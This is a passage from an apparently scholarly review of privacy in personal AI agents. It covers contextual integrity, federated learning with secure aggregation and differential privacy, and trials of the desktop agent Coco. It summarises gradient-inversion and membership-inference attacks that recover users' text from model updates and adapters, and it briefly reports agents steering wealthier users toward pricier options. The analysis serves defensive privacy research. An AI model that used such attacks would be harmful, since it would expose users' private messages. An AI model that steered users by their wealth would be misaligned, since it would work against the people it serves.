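Storing the user's records on a vendor's servers creates a further flow, in which the user is the sender, the vendor is the recipient, the information type is nearly everything, and the transmission principle is whatever the terms of service allow. On-device storage removes this flow, along with others that might follow from it. Nissenbaum points out that companies can legally obtain personal data by buying it, swapping it, or taking over the firm that holds it, but they can't get a user's messages in these ways from a vendor that never received them.

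But every entry in the table stays the same wherever the agent runs. The landlord reads the same sentence about arthritis whether the agent wrote it on a phone or in a data centre. In a hybrid system, the payload sent to the vendor also carries some of the information that a fully local agent would keep on the device.

Some harms involve no outside recipient. Many of the agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested steered richer users towards more expensive options, and an agent on a phone could do this without sending the user's bank balance to anyone. The five parameters describe who receives what, so they fit this case poorly. Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how information is used, and Nissenbaum writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". A norm could then let an agent use a salary to rule out flats the user can't afford, but forbid it from using the salary to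 push up the price.

### Withholding facts and combining them

Nissenbaum rejects the common idea that people must trade privacy for usefulness. Sharing information is appropriate when the setting requires it, so a patient who tells a doctor about their arthritis gives up no privacy.

A user can also lose out when the agent follows the norms. If the agent mentions only step-free access, the landlord may offer a flat with heavy doors and stiff taps. A landlord who knew about the arthritis might have offered to change the taps, or might have chosen another tenant. The agent can't tell which, and the user bears the result, so it's worth asking the user whether to disclose the arthritis. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a paper that tested language models and found that those that leaked less from memory were often less useful too.

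Combining facts creates a different problem. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and says he was the first person whose confession the priest heard. Each remark is harmless alone, but anyone who hears both can identify the murderer. An agent could expose its user in the same way by telling a landlord on Monday that the flat must have a lift, and on Thursday that the user can't attend a viewing because of an appointment at the rheumatology clinic.

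Whether gathering facts on the user's own phone is itself a flow depends on whether the agent counts as a recipient. A notebook would not, but the agent acts on what it holds and answers strangers who write to it. That makes it more like an assistant who has sat in on the user's medical appointments, pay reviews and family calls. The pharmacy sent its receipt to a customer, and the parent sent a message to their child, but neither sent anything to a letting assistant. On this view, the agent is a new recipient even if no data leaves the phone.

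The agent can also infer facts that nobody disclosed. Pharmacy receipts, a falling step count and a complaint about opening jars might suggest arthritis. Nissenbaum argues that the norms for the original data don't automatically apply to what is inferred from it. In her example, a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data and uses the customers' weights and step counts to predict heart disease. The customers' acceptance of step counting doesn't make that prediction acceptable. By the same argument, an agent should treat an inference of arthritis as medical information, even if the inference came from shopping records.

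Contextual integrity is difficult to apply when the user model is an adapter. A norm has to specify a type of information, and Nissenbaum concedes that data with no apparent meaning, such as raw mouse clicks, falls entirely outside the theory's norms. The 65,536 numbers in a small adapter might reflect the user's illness without any single number representing it. If the phone backed up the adapter to the vendor's server, it would be hard to say which norm applied.

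### Other people's information

The user's phone also holds a lot of information about people who never chose to use the agent. The parent who receives money every winter may have explained why in a message. The friend who heard about the plan to leave the hospital may have replied with troubles of their own. The parent and the friend are the subjects of these information flows, and the user can't consent for them.

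Suppose the landlord asks why January's rent might be late. An agent that answered "my user's mother is behind on her heating bills" would be truthful and possibly persuasive. It would also break the mother's confidence, like the friend in one of Nissenbaum's examples who tells others about someone's troubled marriage. The agent would reveal much less by saying "January is expensive for family reasons."

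People usually keep such secrets without being told to. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that they judge what to keep private using information from outside the conversation. The mother may never have written "don't tell anyone", because her child already knew not to. Her archived messages would then contain no such instruction, and encrypting them or storing them locally would not add it.

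Designs for privacy-aware agents can miss this problem. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ARIEL, a system that represents every request for data by the five parameters but always defines the subject as the user. An agent built on this definition would need a separate way to recognise that the bills are the mother's.

### Secrecy, consent and differential privacy

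Other accounts of privacy judge the three messages differently. If privacy means secrecy, all three reduce it, and the one to the doctor reduces it most. Defining privacy as secrecy also makes on-device storage look better than it is, because data kept on the device is secret only until the agent has to use it.

If privacy requires only consent, all three messages are acceptable once the user has agreed to let the agent share data. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, objects that this assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Someone who taps "allow access to messages" while setting up a phone can't foresee a landlord's question two years later. Contextual integrity treats consent as one possible transmission principle, suited only to some flows. The user's agreement to a particular sentence, read just before the agent sends it, is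 much better evidence of consent than a permission granted at setup.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases. That is useful when a company publishes statistics or trains a shared model, but it can't govern an agent's message to a landlord. The message has to state whether the user needs a lift, so it must depend on that user's data. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2022), a project report, calls differential privacy a narrow notion of privacy and warns that misunderstandings of it may help legitimise invasive systems. A vendor could truthfully advertise differentially private training for an agent that tells landlords about its users' illnesses.

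### Unjust and unsettled norms

A norm may be entrenched because it suits powerful people. Landlords expect to see an applicant's finances, but applicants can't ask to see the landlord's, although they might lose their home if a landlord in debt has to sell the building. Nissenbaum acknowledges this objection and hopes her method of evaluation will expose unjust conventions. It could, since it involves checking who loses and whether the arrangement is fair. But the published procedure applies the evaluation only to flows that breach existing norms. An agent that followed the steps literally would hand over the applicant's payslip every time, and somebody else would have to challenge the norm.

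In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) argues against using the theory as a rule for courts. A neutral judge deciding between a technology company and a person whose data it used would have to weigh freedom, efficiency, democracy and other contested values, with no ranking among them. The two sides could also dispute the context itself. Nissenbaum compares people who use a search engine to library patrons doing research, but Google could reply that they are customers, or a product for advertisers. Similarly, an agent's vendor might call it a shopping service while its user considers it a confidential assistant. Diamantis expects the side with more money and patience to win such arguments over time, and practices that survive in court can become entrenched norms themselves.

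The prediction is plausible, but he doesn't test it, and he says that every other available theory may be worse. Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of existing norms also gives people some protection, since a company has to justify departing from them. The presumption helps least with new practices, which include most of what agents do.

Developers could ask people what they expect before writing the rules. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, surveyed more than 450 people, translated their answers into logical rules, and checked the rules for conflicts with individuals' expectations. A survey can record which norms most people accept, but it can't establish that those norms are fair.

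### People who differ within one setting

Two users can want the same agent to share different information in the same setting. In an example from Kim, Yang and Jung (2026), *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention*, an agent booking a hotel might mention a guest's disability so that the hotel can prepare a suitable room, but some guests would rather keep it private. Kim and colleagues let each user's preferences narrow what the norms allow, so the agent may share a fact only if the task calls for it and the user permits it.

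Models don't reliably follow such preferences. Kim and colleagues put users' rules in the prompts of small models, about the size a phone can run. Gemma 3 4B shared 35–41% of the details it should have withheld, depending on the rules. Qwen2.5 7B shared only 2–7%, but it also refused 42–76% of the disclosures it should have made. When they adjusted selected parts of Gemma's internal activity as it ran, it improperly shared only 4–14% and wrongly refused at most 14%.

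ARIEL works from a user's past decisions instead of stated rules. If the user once let a bank see a full social security number to open an account, ARIEL infers that the user would also let the bank see part of the number for the same purpose. If no earlier decision settles a request, it prompts the user to decide. ARIEL's error in recognising requests the user would approve was up to 40.6% lower than that of a language model given the same past decisions, and it remained effective with as few as 20 of them.

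However, Flemings and colleagues assume that nobody designs requests to manipulate the agent, and landlords and booking sites have reasons to design such requests. Past approvals are also a form of behaviour, so inferring a user's preferences from them raises the difficulties that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For example, a user who tapped "allow" because a form was tedious has unintentionally set a precedent.

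### Loose use of the theory

Much of the research on agents and privacy cites contextual integrity without fully applying it. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews nine studies and finds that only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The other eight measured things such as leaks of "sensitive" data, how little an agent shares, or compliance with the law. Photographing a stranger on a train, for example, may be legal but could still violate privacy norms. Most of the studies also used "context" to mean the task at hand, which leaves out the purposes that a setting such as medicine serves.

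The problem extends beyond language models. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) report in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of how people use computers rarely apply the full framework when they evaluate information flows.

Researchers can reply that an agent has no practical way to hold a moral inquiry before every email, and that a simple rule such as "share only what the task needs" would already have kept the diagnosis out of the letter to the landlord. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that the earlier studies are still useful. Their criticism matters most when someone uses a score from such a study to claim that an agent protects privacy. If a test counted every mention of arthritis as a leak, an agent could improve its score by hiding the illness from the user's rheumatologist.

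## Proofs and attacks: training on private data without collecting it

Developers also want private records to improve the model that all their users share, and the most useful examples are on those users' phones. In federated learning, each phone uses its own data to compute an update to the shared model, then sends that update as a list of numbers instead of sending the raw data, such as messages. The updates from many phones are combined to train the model. Mathematicians have proved limits on what those numbers can reveal under certain conditions, and attackers have shown how much text they can recover when the conditions don't hold.

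### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks a group of devices and sends them the model's current weights, θₜ.
2. Each device *k* trains the model on its own *nₖ* examples. It takes one or more steps of the form θ ← θ − η∇*L*, where *L* measures how badly the model predicts the device's text, the gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which *L* rises fastest, and η is the step size.
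3. The device sends back the total change in the weights, Δₖ, which is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more examples, and adds the result to the model.

If *n* is the total number of examples, the new weights are:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Σₖ (*nₖ*/*n*) Δₖ

For example, if training on one phone's 300 messages raises a weight by 0.4 and training on another phone's 100 messages lowers it by 0.2, the server raises the weight by 0.25. The server then starts another round with a new group of devices.

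The server never receives a message, but it does receive each phone's update separately.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing individual updates. In the protocol that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number for each weight. One phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

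Suppose three phones have updates of 3, 5 and −2 for some weight. The first and second phones share a secret number, 40, which the first adds to its update and the second subtracts. The first and third share 17, which the first subtracts and the third adds. The second and third share 9, which the second adds and the third subtracts. The phones therefore send 26, −26 and 6. These add up to 6, as the original updates do, but none of them shows what any phone computed. The real protocol uses much larger numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value looks completely random. Phones often disconnect partway through, so each phone also splits its secrets among the others. If enough phones remain, they can help the server cancel any leftover masks.

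The server still learns the exact sum of the updates. If it secretly runs all but one of the phones in a group, it can subtract their updates from the sum to recover the remaining one. The sum also isn't guaranteed to hide what the updates contain, since an address that only one person in the group has typed still affects the total.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts an exact limit on each person's influence. A training procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results:

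Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for the bound to fail. Suppose a user has told friends about leaving the hospital. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the user's participation makes training at most 2.7 times as likely to produce a model that completes "I'm leaving the" with "hospital".

Federated averaging needs two changes to meet this definition. The first is clipping, which limits each device's influence. The length of an update, ‖Δₖ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a limit *C*, the device scales the whole update down:

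Δ̃ₖ = Δₖ · min(1, *C*/‖Δₖ‖)

The other change is noise. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds a random number to each weight of the sum, and divides by the number of devices, *m*. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ*C*, where σ is the noise multiplier:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/*m*)(Σₖ Δ̃ₖ + noise)

Each round adds to the privacy loss, so ε is larger for a whole training run than for one round. The bound covers every attack on the released model, including ones nobody has invented yet. But if the server adds the noise, users must trust its operator not to look at the updates first.

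### Google's keyboard

Google uses this method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, which suggests the next word as people type. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) describes a Spanish-language model that Google trained for 2,000 rounds over six days, with 6,500 devices in each round. A phone could take part at most once a day. Google reported ρ = 0.81 for the whole run, where ρ is a related measure of privacy that is easier to add up over many rounds. With δ at one in ten billion, that is equivalent to an ε of about 9.

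By 2023, Google had trained more than 20 Gboard models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, two of them also with secure aggregation, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. All of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction had a formal differential privacy guarantee by then, and Google required one for new models to launch. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Xu and Zhang put the total at more than 30, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69.

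At the lower end of this range, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, but at the upper end the limit is about 880,000 times, which is almost no guarantee. The actual protection is probably much better, because the calculation assumes an attacker who sees the model after every round and knows everyone else's data, though the mathematics alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Why an update contains its text

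Without noise, an update can reveal a lot. Gradient inversion means reconstructing training data from the updates that a device sends. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, explain why it works on language models. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of *d* numbers. Suppose a message has *T* tokens, and their lists form the rows of a matrix *Z*. A layer of the model multiplies *Z* by its weights *W* to get *Q* = *ZW*. The gradient for those weights is then:

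∂*L*/∂*W* = *Z*ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*Q*

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token lists in *Z*. In the language model GPT-J-6B, *d* is 4,096, but the gradient columns for a 16-token message all lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions. The list for a token that wasn't in the message is very unlikely to lie in that space by chance. The attacker knows the model's weights, so they can try every token in the vocabulary and keep the ones whose lists do. In later layers, each list also depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker can test "I'm leaving the" with each possible next token and rebuild the message in order.

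Models that use one table to read tokens and another to write them leak tokens even more directly, because training changes only the rows of the reading table that belong to tokens in the text. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) used this to identify 866 of the 921 different tokens in one update, with no false matches.

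It's harder to separate several messages whose gradients the device has averaged. The method that Li and Li (2026) describe in *SOMP* first assembles candidate sentences from plausible tokens, then computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced. It picks the candidate that best fits the observed gradient, subtracts that candidate's share, and repeats the search on what remains. Suppose the model has only three weights and the observed gradient is (0.5, 0, 0.45):

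| Candidate sentence | Its gradient | Fit at first | Fit after subtracting the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lease ends in June" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| "The lease ends in July" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| "My hands hurt again" | (0, 0, 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The sentence about July fits the gradient fairly well at first, but only because it resembles the sentence about June. Once the attacker subtracts the June sentence's contribution, only the sentence about hands still fits. The June and hands sentences are the correct ones, and together they account for the whole gradient.

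### What attackers recovered in 2026

*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server recovered almost every word from adapter updates that covered 128 sentences. The adapters pass each token's list of numbers through a narrower layer and then widen it again. Many developers had expected adapters to leak less than full models, because a device that trains only an adapter sends far fewer numbers.

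However, this attack can't identify more different tokens than the narrow layer has units. With GPT2-Large, it recovered 128 very short sentences perfectly but got nothing from 64 longer ones. Chen and colleagues made the narrow layer half as wide as the model's own lists, which is very wide for an adapter, and they did not test LoRA. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested a LoRA-type adapter. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, its attack recovered 97% of the words in four sentences when the device trained the full model, and 56% when it trained only the adapter. The share of adjacent word pairs recovered fell further, from 93% to 36%. So small adapters make the text harder to recover, but a reader could still learn a lot from half the words in a message about an illness.

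| Attack | Attacker | Model | Text behind the update | Recovered with no added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, January | Server | Qwen2.5-7B, adapters only | 128 sentences | About 100% of words |
| Li and Li, March | Server | GPT-J-6B | 8 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 88% of words |
| Meerza and colleagues, April | Server | Llama 2 7B, LoRA-type adapter only | 4 sentences | 56% of words |
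| Kalikman and colleagues, June | Server | Gemma 3 4B | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92% of words |
| Shrikanth and colleagues, November | Another participant | Pythia-160M | 128 sentences of up to 16 tokens, from 4 participants | 78% of sentences, word for word |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different texts and measures. Li and Li made the most progress with long texts. On the same eight reviews, the best earlier method recovered 69% of the words, and their method still recovered some meaningful text from 128 reviews. In another of their tests, with GPT-2 and short film reviews, the server could still recover 96% of the words when the device went through its data 20 times before sending anything.

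The November attack is different because it works even if the server is honest. Every participant receives the model before and after each round, so any participant can subtract the earlier version from the later one to get the average update. They can then remove their own contribution, which leaves the average for everyone else. Secure aggregation can't prevent this because it hides individual updates but still releases their sum.

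Each distinct token in a candidate sentence gives a separate estimate of how strongly that sentence contributed to the update. Shrikanth and colleagues accept the sentence only if at least three of these estimates agree and one of them comes from near the end of the sentence. They then subtract the accepted sentences and search again. In the test in the table, the first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found another 49, all of them correct. The method made more mistakes on longer texts. On emails of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong.

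Larger groups give some protection. When an update was computed from 512 very short sentences, the attack recovered just over 40% of them, and recovery approached zero as the amount of text grew. The keyboard's rounds of 6,500 devices are probably far too large for the attack to work. A few clinics that train a model together on their patients' notes would be much more exposed. The attack also requires participants to train all of the model's weights, and it works fully on only one family of model designs.

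### What the defences cost

In the November tests, clipping made no difference, but even the smallest amount of noise reduced the number of exactly recovered sentences from 100 to zero. The same noise may not stop other attacks. Kalikman and colleagues also tested DAGER, an attack from 2024, and found that it failed completely once they added a little noise. At the same noise level, their own attack recovered 97% of the words in a single passage, and it still recovered 71% when the noise was 100 times stronger.

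Noise may still be useful. When the update was computed from eight passages, the strongest noise the researchers used in the recovery tests cut recovery to 19%. Gemma's quiz accuracy hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times stronger than that, so developers could add more without losing much accuracy. None of these tests measured formal differential privacy, because the researchers added noise without clipping the updates or calculating ε.

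Chen and colleagues did clip the updates. A noise multiplier of 2 cut the recovery of words to below 2%. They argue that protection this strong makes a model unusable, because accuracy on a classification task fell from 81.2% to 69.2%. But they measured that drop with a noise multiplier of 10, five times what they needed to stop the attack, so the loss of accuracy at 2 is probably smaller. Their experiment is also weak because the server adds the noise after it has received the updates, although the server is the attacker they have in mind.

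They also tried pruning, in which the device sends only the largest entries of its update. When the device dropped 90% of the entries, the attacker still recovered about 65% of the words. Recovery fell below 5% only when the device dropped 99.9% of the entries, which left the update of little use for training.

Another approach is to change the text before training. In *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a program replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token in the model. It chooses replacements that keep the model's internal activity close to what the original text would produce. An attacker who reverses the update then gets the wrong words. The strongest attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and the best models reached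 an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.92, comparable to models trained on the real text. The method also resisted attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Unlike differential privacy, it has no proven limit on what future attacks could recover. It may also be a poor choice for an adapter that should learn to write like its user, since the adapter would train on words the user never wrote.

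### A shared model and a personal model

Differential privacy works well for the keyboard because the noise is added to the sum of thousands of people's updates. In a model with 10,000 weights, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight of the sum produces noise with a total length of about √10,000 = 100. If each update is clipped to a length of 1 and there is only one person, the noise is about 100 times as long as that person's update.

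| | Shared model, 1,000 devices | One user's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise on the sum | About 100 | About 100 |
| Number of devices to divide by | 1,000 | 1 |
| Length of the noise after averaging | About 0.1 | About 100 |
| Greatest possible length of the average update | 1 | 1 |

If the updates from the 1,000 devices point in roughly the same direction, their average is up to ten times as long as the noise, so the model can learn from it. For the single user, the noise is at least 100 times as long as the update, so the noisy update points in an almost random direction and the model would learn almost nothing about its user.

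Even this much noise wouldn't hide everything. The model needs all 10,000 numbers to be roughly right, but an attacker who suspects that the user wrote a particular sentence can compute its update and look only along that update's direction. The noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1, equal to the update's maximum length. If the user was as likely to have written the sentence as not, and its update had a length of 1, the attacker would guess correctly about 69% of the time. To make the personal model as accurate as the shared one, the developer would have to cut the noise to a thousandth of that level, and the attacker would then be right practically every time.

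More computing power or better engineering won't remove the conflict between differential privacy and personalization. Differential privacy ensures that a model would turn out much the same without any one person's data. Users want that from a shared model, but a personal model is useful only if it would have turned out differently for someone else. An adapter that was equally likely to result from any user's messages couldn't encode that this user avoids noise or is short of money in January.

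A developer could protect single messages instead of the whole user by limiting how much each message can change the adapter. That would help protect a friend who confided something in one message. It would do much less to hide the user's arthritis if 50 messages mention it. The protection weakens with each repetition, and an adapter learns mainly from what is repeated. A sensible design therefore uses federated learning with differential privacy for the shared model and keeps the personal adapter on the device.

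### Training that never leaves the device

If the device trains the adapter itself and sends nothing, an attacker has no update to reverse. *LOCAL* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this on a single graphics card while the agent is in use. After the agent acts, the model judges how well the action worked from what happens next, such as a correction from the user or an error from a tool. The system uses these judgements to train a LoRA adapter.

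Memory is the main constraint. The card has 24 gigabytes, and a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 13.5. The rest has to hold the adapter, its training data, and the cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already read so that it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation for every reply. In the tests, memory use peaked at between 21.6 and 23.5 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can handle but a phone can't.

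Each adapter update also makes the cached results out of date, because they came from the previous version. Liu and colleagues label each result with the adapter version that produced it and recompute the most useful ones when the card is idle.

Training also competes with the user's requests for the graphics card. The system divides training into short steps and lets the requests go first. In a run of 24 simulated customer-service tasks, it updated the adapter 34 times, and 95% of requests waited less than 1.5 seconds for the card, compared with 4.4 seconds when the system handled all work in order of arrival. Letting requests interrupt training slowed it by about a fifth.

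These results show that local training is practical on good hardware, but not that it makes the agent more faithful to its user, because the researchers measured speed and memory and left the quality of learning for later work. An adapter that learns from a user's next reply could also pick up the bias towards immediate approval that Anderson and colleagues criticise in ordinary training, because that reply shows whether the user was pleased.

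### If someone copies the device or the adapter

Local training protects data from the server and from other participants, but everything it uses is still on the device. A thief who gets into an unlocked laptop can read the messages, the agent's notes and the saved interactions without gradient inversion. Encryption protects the data while the laptop is switched off, but a running agent has to read it unencrypted, and malicious software with the same permissions can do so too. People who never touch the device may also be able to infer some of its contents from the agent's visible choices.

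An adapter can also leave the device by itself, for example in a cloud backup or when the user moves to a new phone. Nobody can read the user's messages from the adapter's numbers, but if the underlying language model is public, anyone with a copy of the adapter can attach it to that model and see how it changes the model's behaviour.

An attacker can use membership inference to work out whether a particular record was used to train a model. A model usually predicts text from its training data better than other text. The attacker can therefore compare how well the model predicts a sentence such as "I'm handing in my notice in March" with and without the adapter. If the prediction is much better with the adapter, the sentence was probably in the training data.

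Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks of this kind in *LoRA-Leak*, including five that use the original model for comparison. The attacks reached an AUC of 0.775 even with cautious training settings, meaning that a random training record would score higher than a random record from outside the training data 77.5% of the time. Only two of four defences reduced the risk without making the model much worse: randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training, and leaving some of the model's layers without an adapter.

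A score of 0.775 is far from proof that a user wrote a particular sentence. The attacker also has to guess the wording, and a match doesn't show that the sentence is true, since the user might have been quoting a friend. But Ran and colleagues trained their adapters on standard datasets, and the risk could be higher for an adapter trained on years of one person's messages. The same facts would recur many times in those messages, and models tend to memorise what is repeated.

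The user also has few ways to limit the damage. They can't disable a stolen copy of an adapter the way they can change a stolen password, so someone who has the copy can keep testing sentences on it. Even on the user's own device, deleting a message doesn't remove what the adapter learned from it. To remove what it learned from the messages about leaving the hospital, the device would have to restore a version of the adapter from before it trained on them and repeat all the later training without them.

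## Trials of helpfulness: does local context make an agent more useful?

An archive or adapter that a thief could copy is worth keeping only if it makes the agent noticeably more useful. Most of the relevant trials test proactive agents, which offer help without being asked. These agents need personal context more than a chatbot does, because they must work out from the user's activity what the user is doing and whether to interrupt. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study in which 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate.

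### How Coco learns when to interrupt

Shao and colleagues call their desktop agent Coco. Its observer, a model that runs on the user's machine, reads recent screenshots and the user's clicks and keystrokes. It then writes a short description of what the user did, a guess at the user's immediate goal, a reason for or against offering help, and a yes-or-no decision. This takes about three seconds on a desktop graphics card. If the decision is yes, a small pop-up offers help, which a second agent prepares.

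Before each decision, the observer also receives its latest descriptions and the statements about the user in its graph that are most relevant to the current activity. If the user has several flat listings open, for example, it might receive the statement "compares rents in a spreadsheet before arranging viewings".

Coco learns from what the user does next. If the user accepts an offer, Coco keeps that decision as a good example. If the user dismisses the offer, the model rewrites the decision as a no. An agent with only these two signals could learn to stay silent, because users can't dismiss offers it never makes. Coco therefore also searches its records for needs it missed. If the user repeated the same steps, got stuck or opened a chatbot, Coco may mark an earlier moment as a missed chance to offer help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible needs, not confirmed preferences.

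The agent can use the resulting examples either for prompt evolution or to train a LoRA adapter. In prompt evolution, the model compares its predictions with the corrected examples, then adds, rewords or deletes plain-language rules in its own instructions, up to a limit of 50.

Coco is a hybrid system. Its observer runs on the device, but the agent that prepares the help currently works better with larger models in the cloud, and the context it retrieves may leave the device.

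### A benchmark with simulated users

To test Coco without collecting private data, Shao and colleagues took screen recordings of 108 long tasks from an existing benchmark for computer-using agents. They invented four users with different attitudes to being helped, and had a language model decide at each moment whether each user would want an offer of help. They kept a decision only if two further runs agreed, and people reviewed the moments marked yes. But the preferences Coco had to learn came from another language model following a written description.

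The main measure is the F1 score. Suppose an agent could offer help at 100 moments and the user would welcome it at 30 of them. The agent makes 20 offers, of which 12 are welcome. Its precision, the share of its offers that were welcome, is 12/20 = 0.6. Its recall, the share of welcome moments that it caught, is 12/30 = 0.4. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.48

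An agent that never offered anything would make the right decision at 70 of the 100 moments, but its F1 would be zero.

Three models small enough to run locally had F1 scores, averaged over the four users, of 0.12–0.19 before adaptation and 0.35–0.48 with the better of Coco's two methods. Shao and colleagues also gave the unadapted models the user description that the labelling model had followed. This raised their scores to only 0.27–0.39, so examples of a user's reactions were more useful than an accurate written profile.

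The results behind the average differed widely between the simulated users. The table shows the results for the 9-billion-parameter model with prompt evolution, next to the score of an agent that offered help at every moment.

| Simulated user | Moments when help was welcome | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
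| Delegates eagerly | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants to learn, welcomes help when stuck | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the two users who often wanted help, and for both of them an agent that always offered help would have scored higher. Shao and colleagues argue that Coco didn't just interrupt more, because precision and accuracy also rose. Coco made the right decision 78% of the time, compared with 35% for an agent that always offered. But an agent that always helped the eager delegator and never helped the others would have been right 81% of the time. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that Coco learns how often a person wants help than that it learns when they want it.

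Coco also made more unwanted offers. The false-alarm rate is the percentage of times the agent offered help when the user wanted none. With the 9-billion-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues call the rates after adaptation "slightly higher", which is a fairer description of the largest model's results, where prompt evolution raised the rate from 9% to 13%. In a separate recording of one researcher's work, the observer had 80 decisions to make in half an hour. If the researcher had wanted no help at 60 of those moments, a 25% rate would have meant 15 unwanted offers.

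### What the accumulated context adds

Shao and colleagues also ran Coco without the accumulated context, so the observer saw only the current activity but could still learn from feedback. This is the most direct test of whether a long record of the user helps. With prompt evolution, F1 fell from 0.48 to 0.39 for the smallest model, from 0.43 to 0.40 for the largest, and from 0.32 to 0.30 for the third. With adapters, F1 fell much further for the smallest model, from 0.46 to 0.29, and by about 0.02 for each of the other two.

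The record helped every model, but two of them only slightly. Most of the improvement came from learning how the user had responded to offers. Those responses are also personal context, but they're far less revealing than a continuous record of the screen. A developer could build an agent that timed its offers reasonably well but stored little more than a few dozen rules about interruptions.

A long record is more clearly useful when the agent has to answer questions about the past. On one test with very long conversation histories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 38% of questions correctly without a memory system and 83% with Coco's. On another test, where the model could read the whole history at once, its accuracy fell from 90% to 75% when it used Coco's memory instead. A memory system loses details, so it is worth using only when the history is too long for the model to read in full, as years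 of messages would easily be.

### A week with ten people

Ten people then used Coco on their own work for a week. It ran the 9-billion-parameter model with prompt evolution, and the observations stayed on each user's machine. Shao and colleagues collected only counts of how people responded. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened pop-up as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need.

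The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. Six of the ten people received no helpful suggestions on the first day, but all six later received some. Shao and colleagues couldn't read the participants' private data, so they examined the rules Coco had learned from a member of their own team. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" was often a chance to help. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document to check it. This suggests that Coco can learn to tell moments apart in ways the benchmark scores don't clearly reflect.

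However, the study had no control group, and the score can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. If a user approves 4 offers in a day, ignores 8, and asks for help 12 times, the F1 score is 0.29. If the user later asks only twice a day and nothing else changes, the score rises to 0.44. The user might be asking less because Coco now anticipates their needs, or because they've lost interest in it. A second group using Coco with its learning switched off would have helped separate these explanations. Shao and colleagues note that people may also want help without asking for it, so the study probably undercounts missed needs.

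During the week-long trial, a local observer was able to run while people did real work, and its offers came to match their responses more closely. The trial doesn't show whether anyone finished more work or did it better.

### Inferring facts about the user

Coco's method for writing statements about the user comes from the general user model that Shaikh and colleagues introduced in 2025. Separate parts of that system propose statements from new observations, find related statements, and revise them together. For example, the system had noted with confidence 0.6 that a user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After it recorded the user sending recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 1.0. Each statement also has a decay score, so "is debugging a memory leak" fades from searches sooner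 than "is a Ph.D. student".

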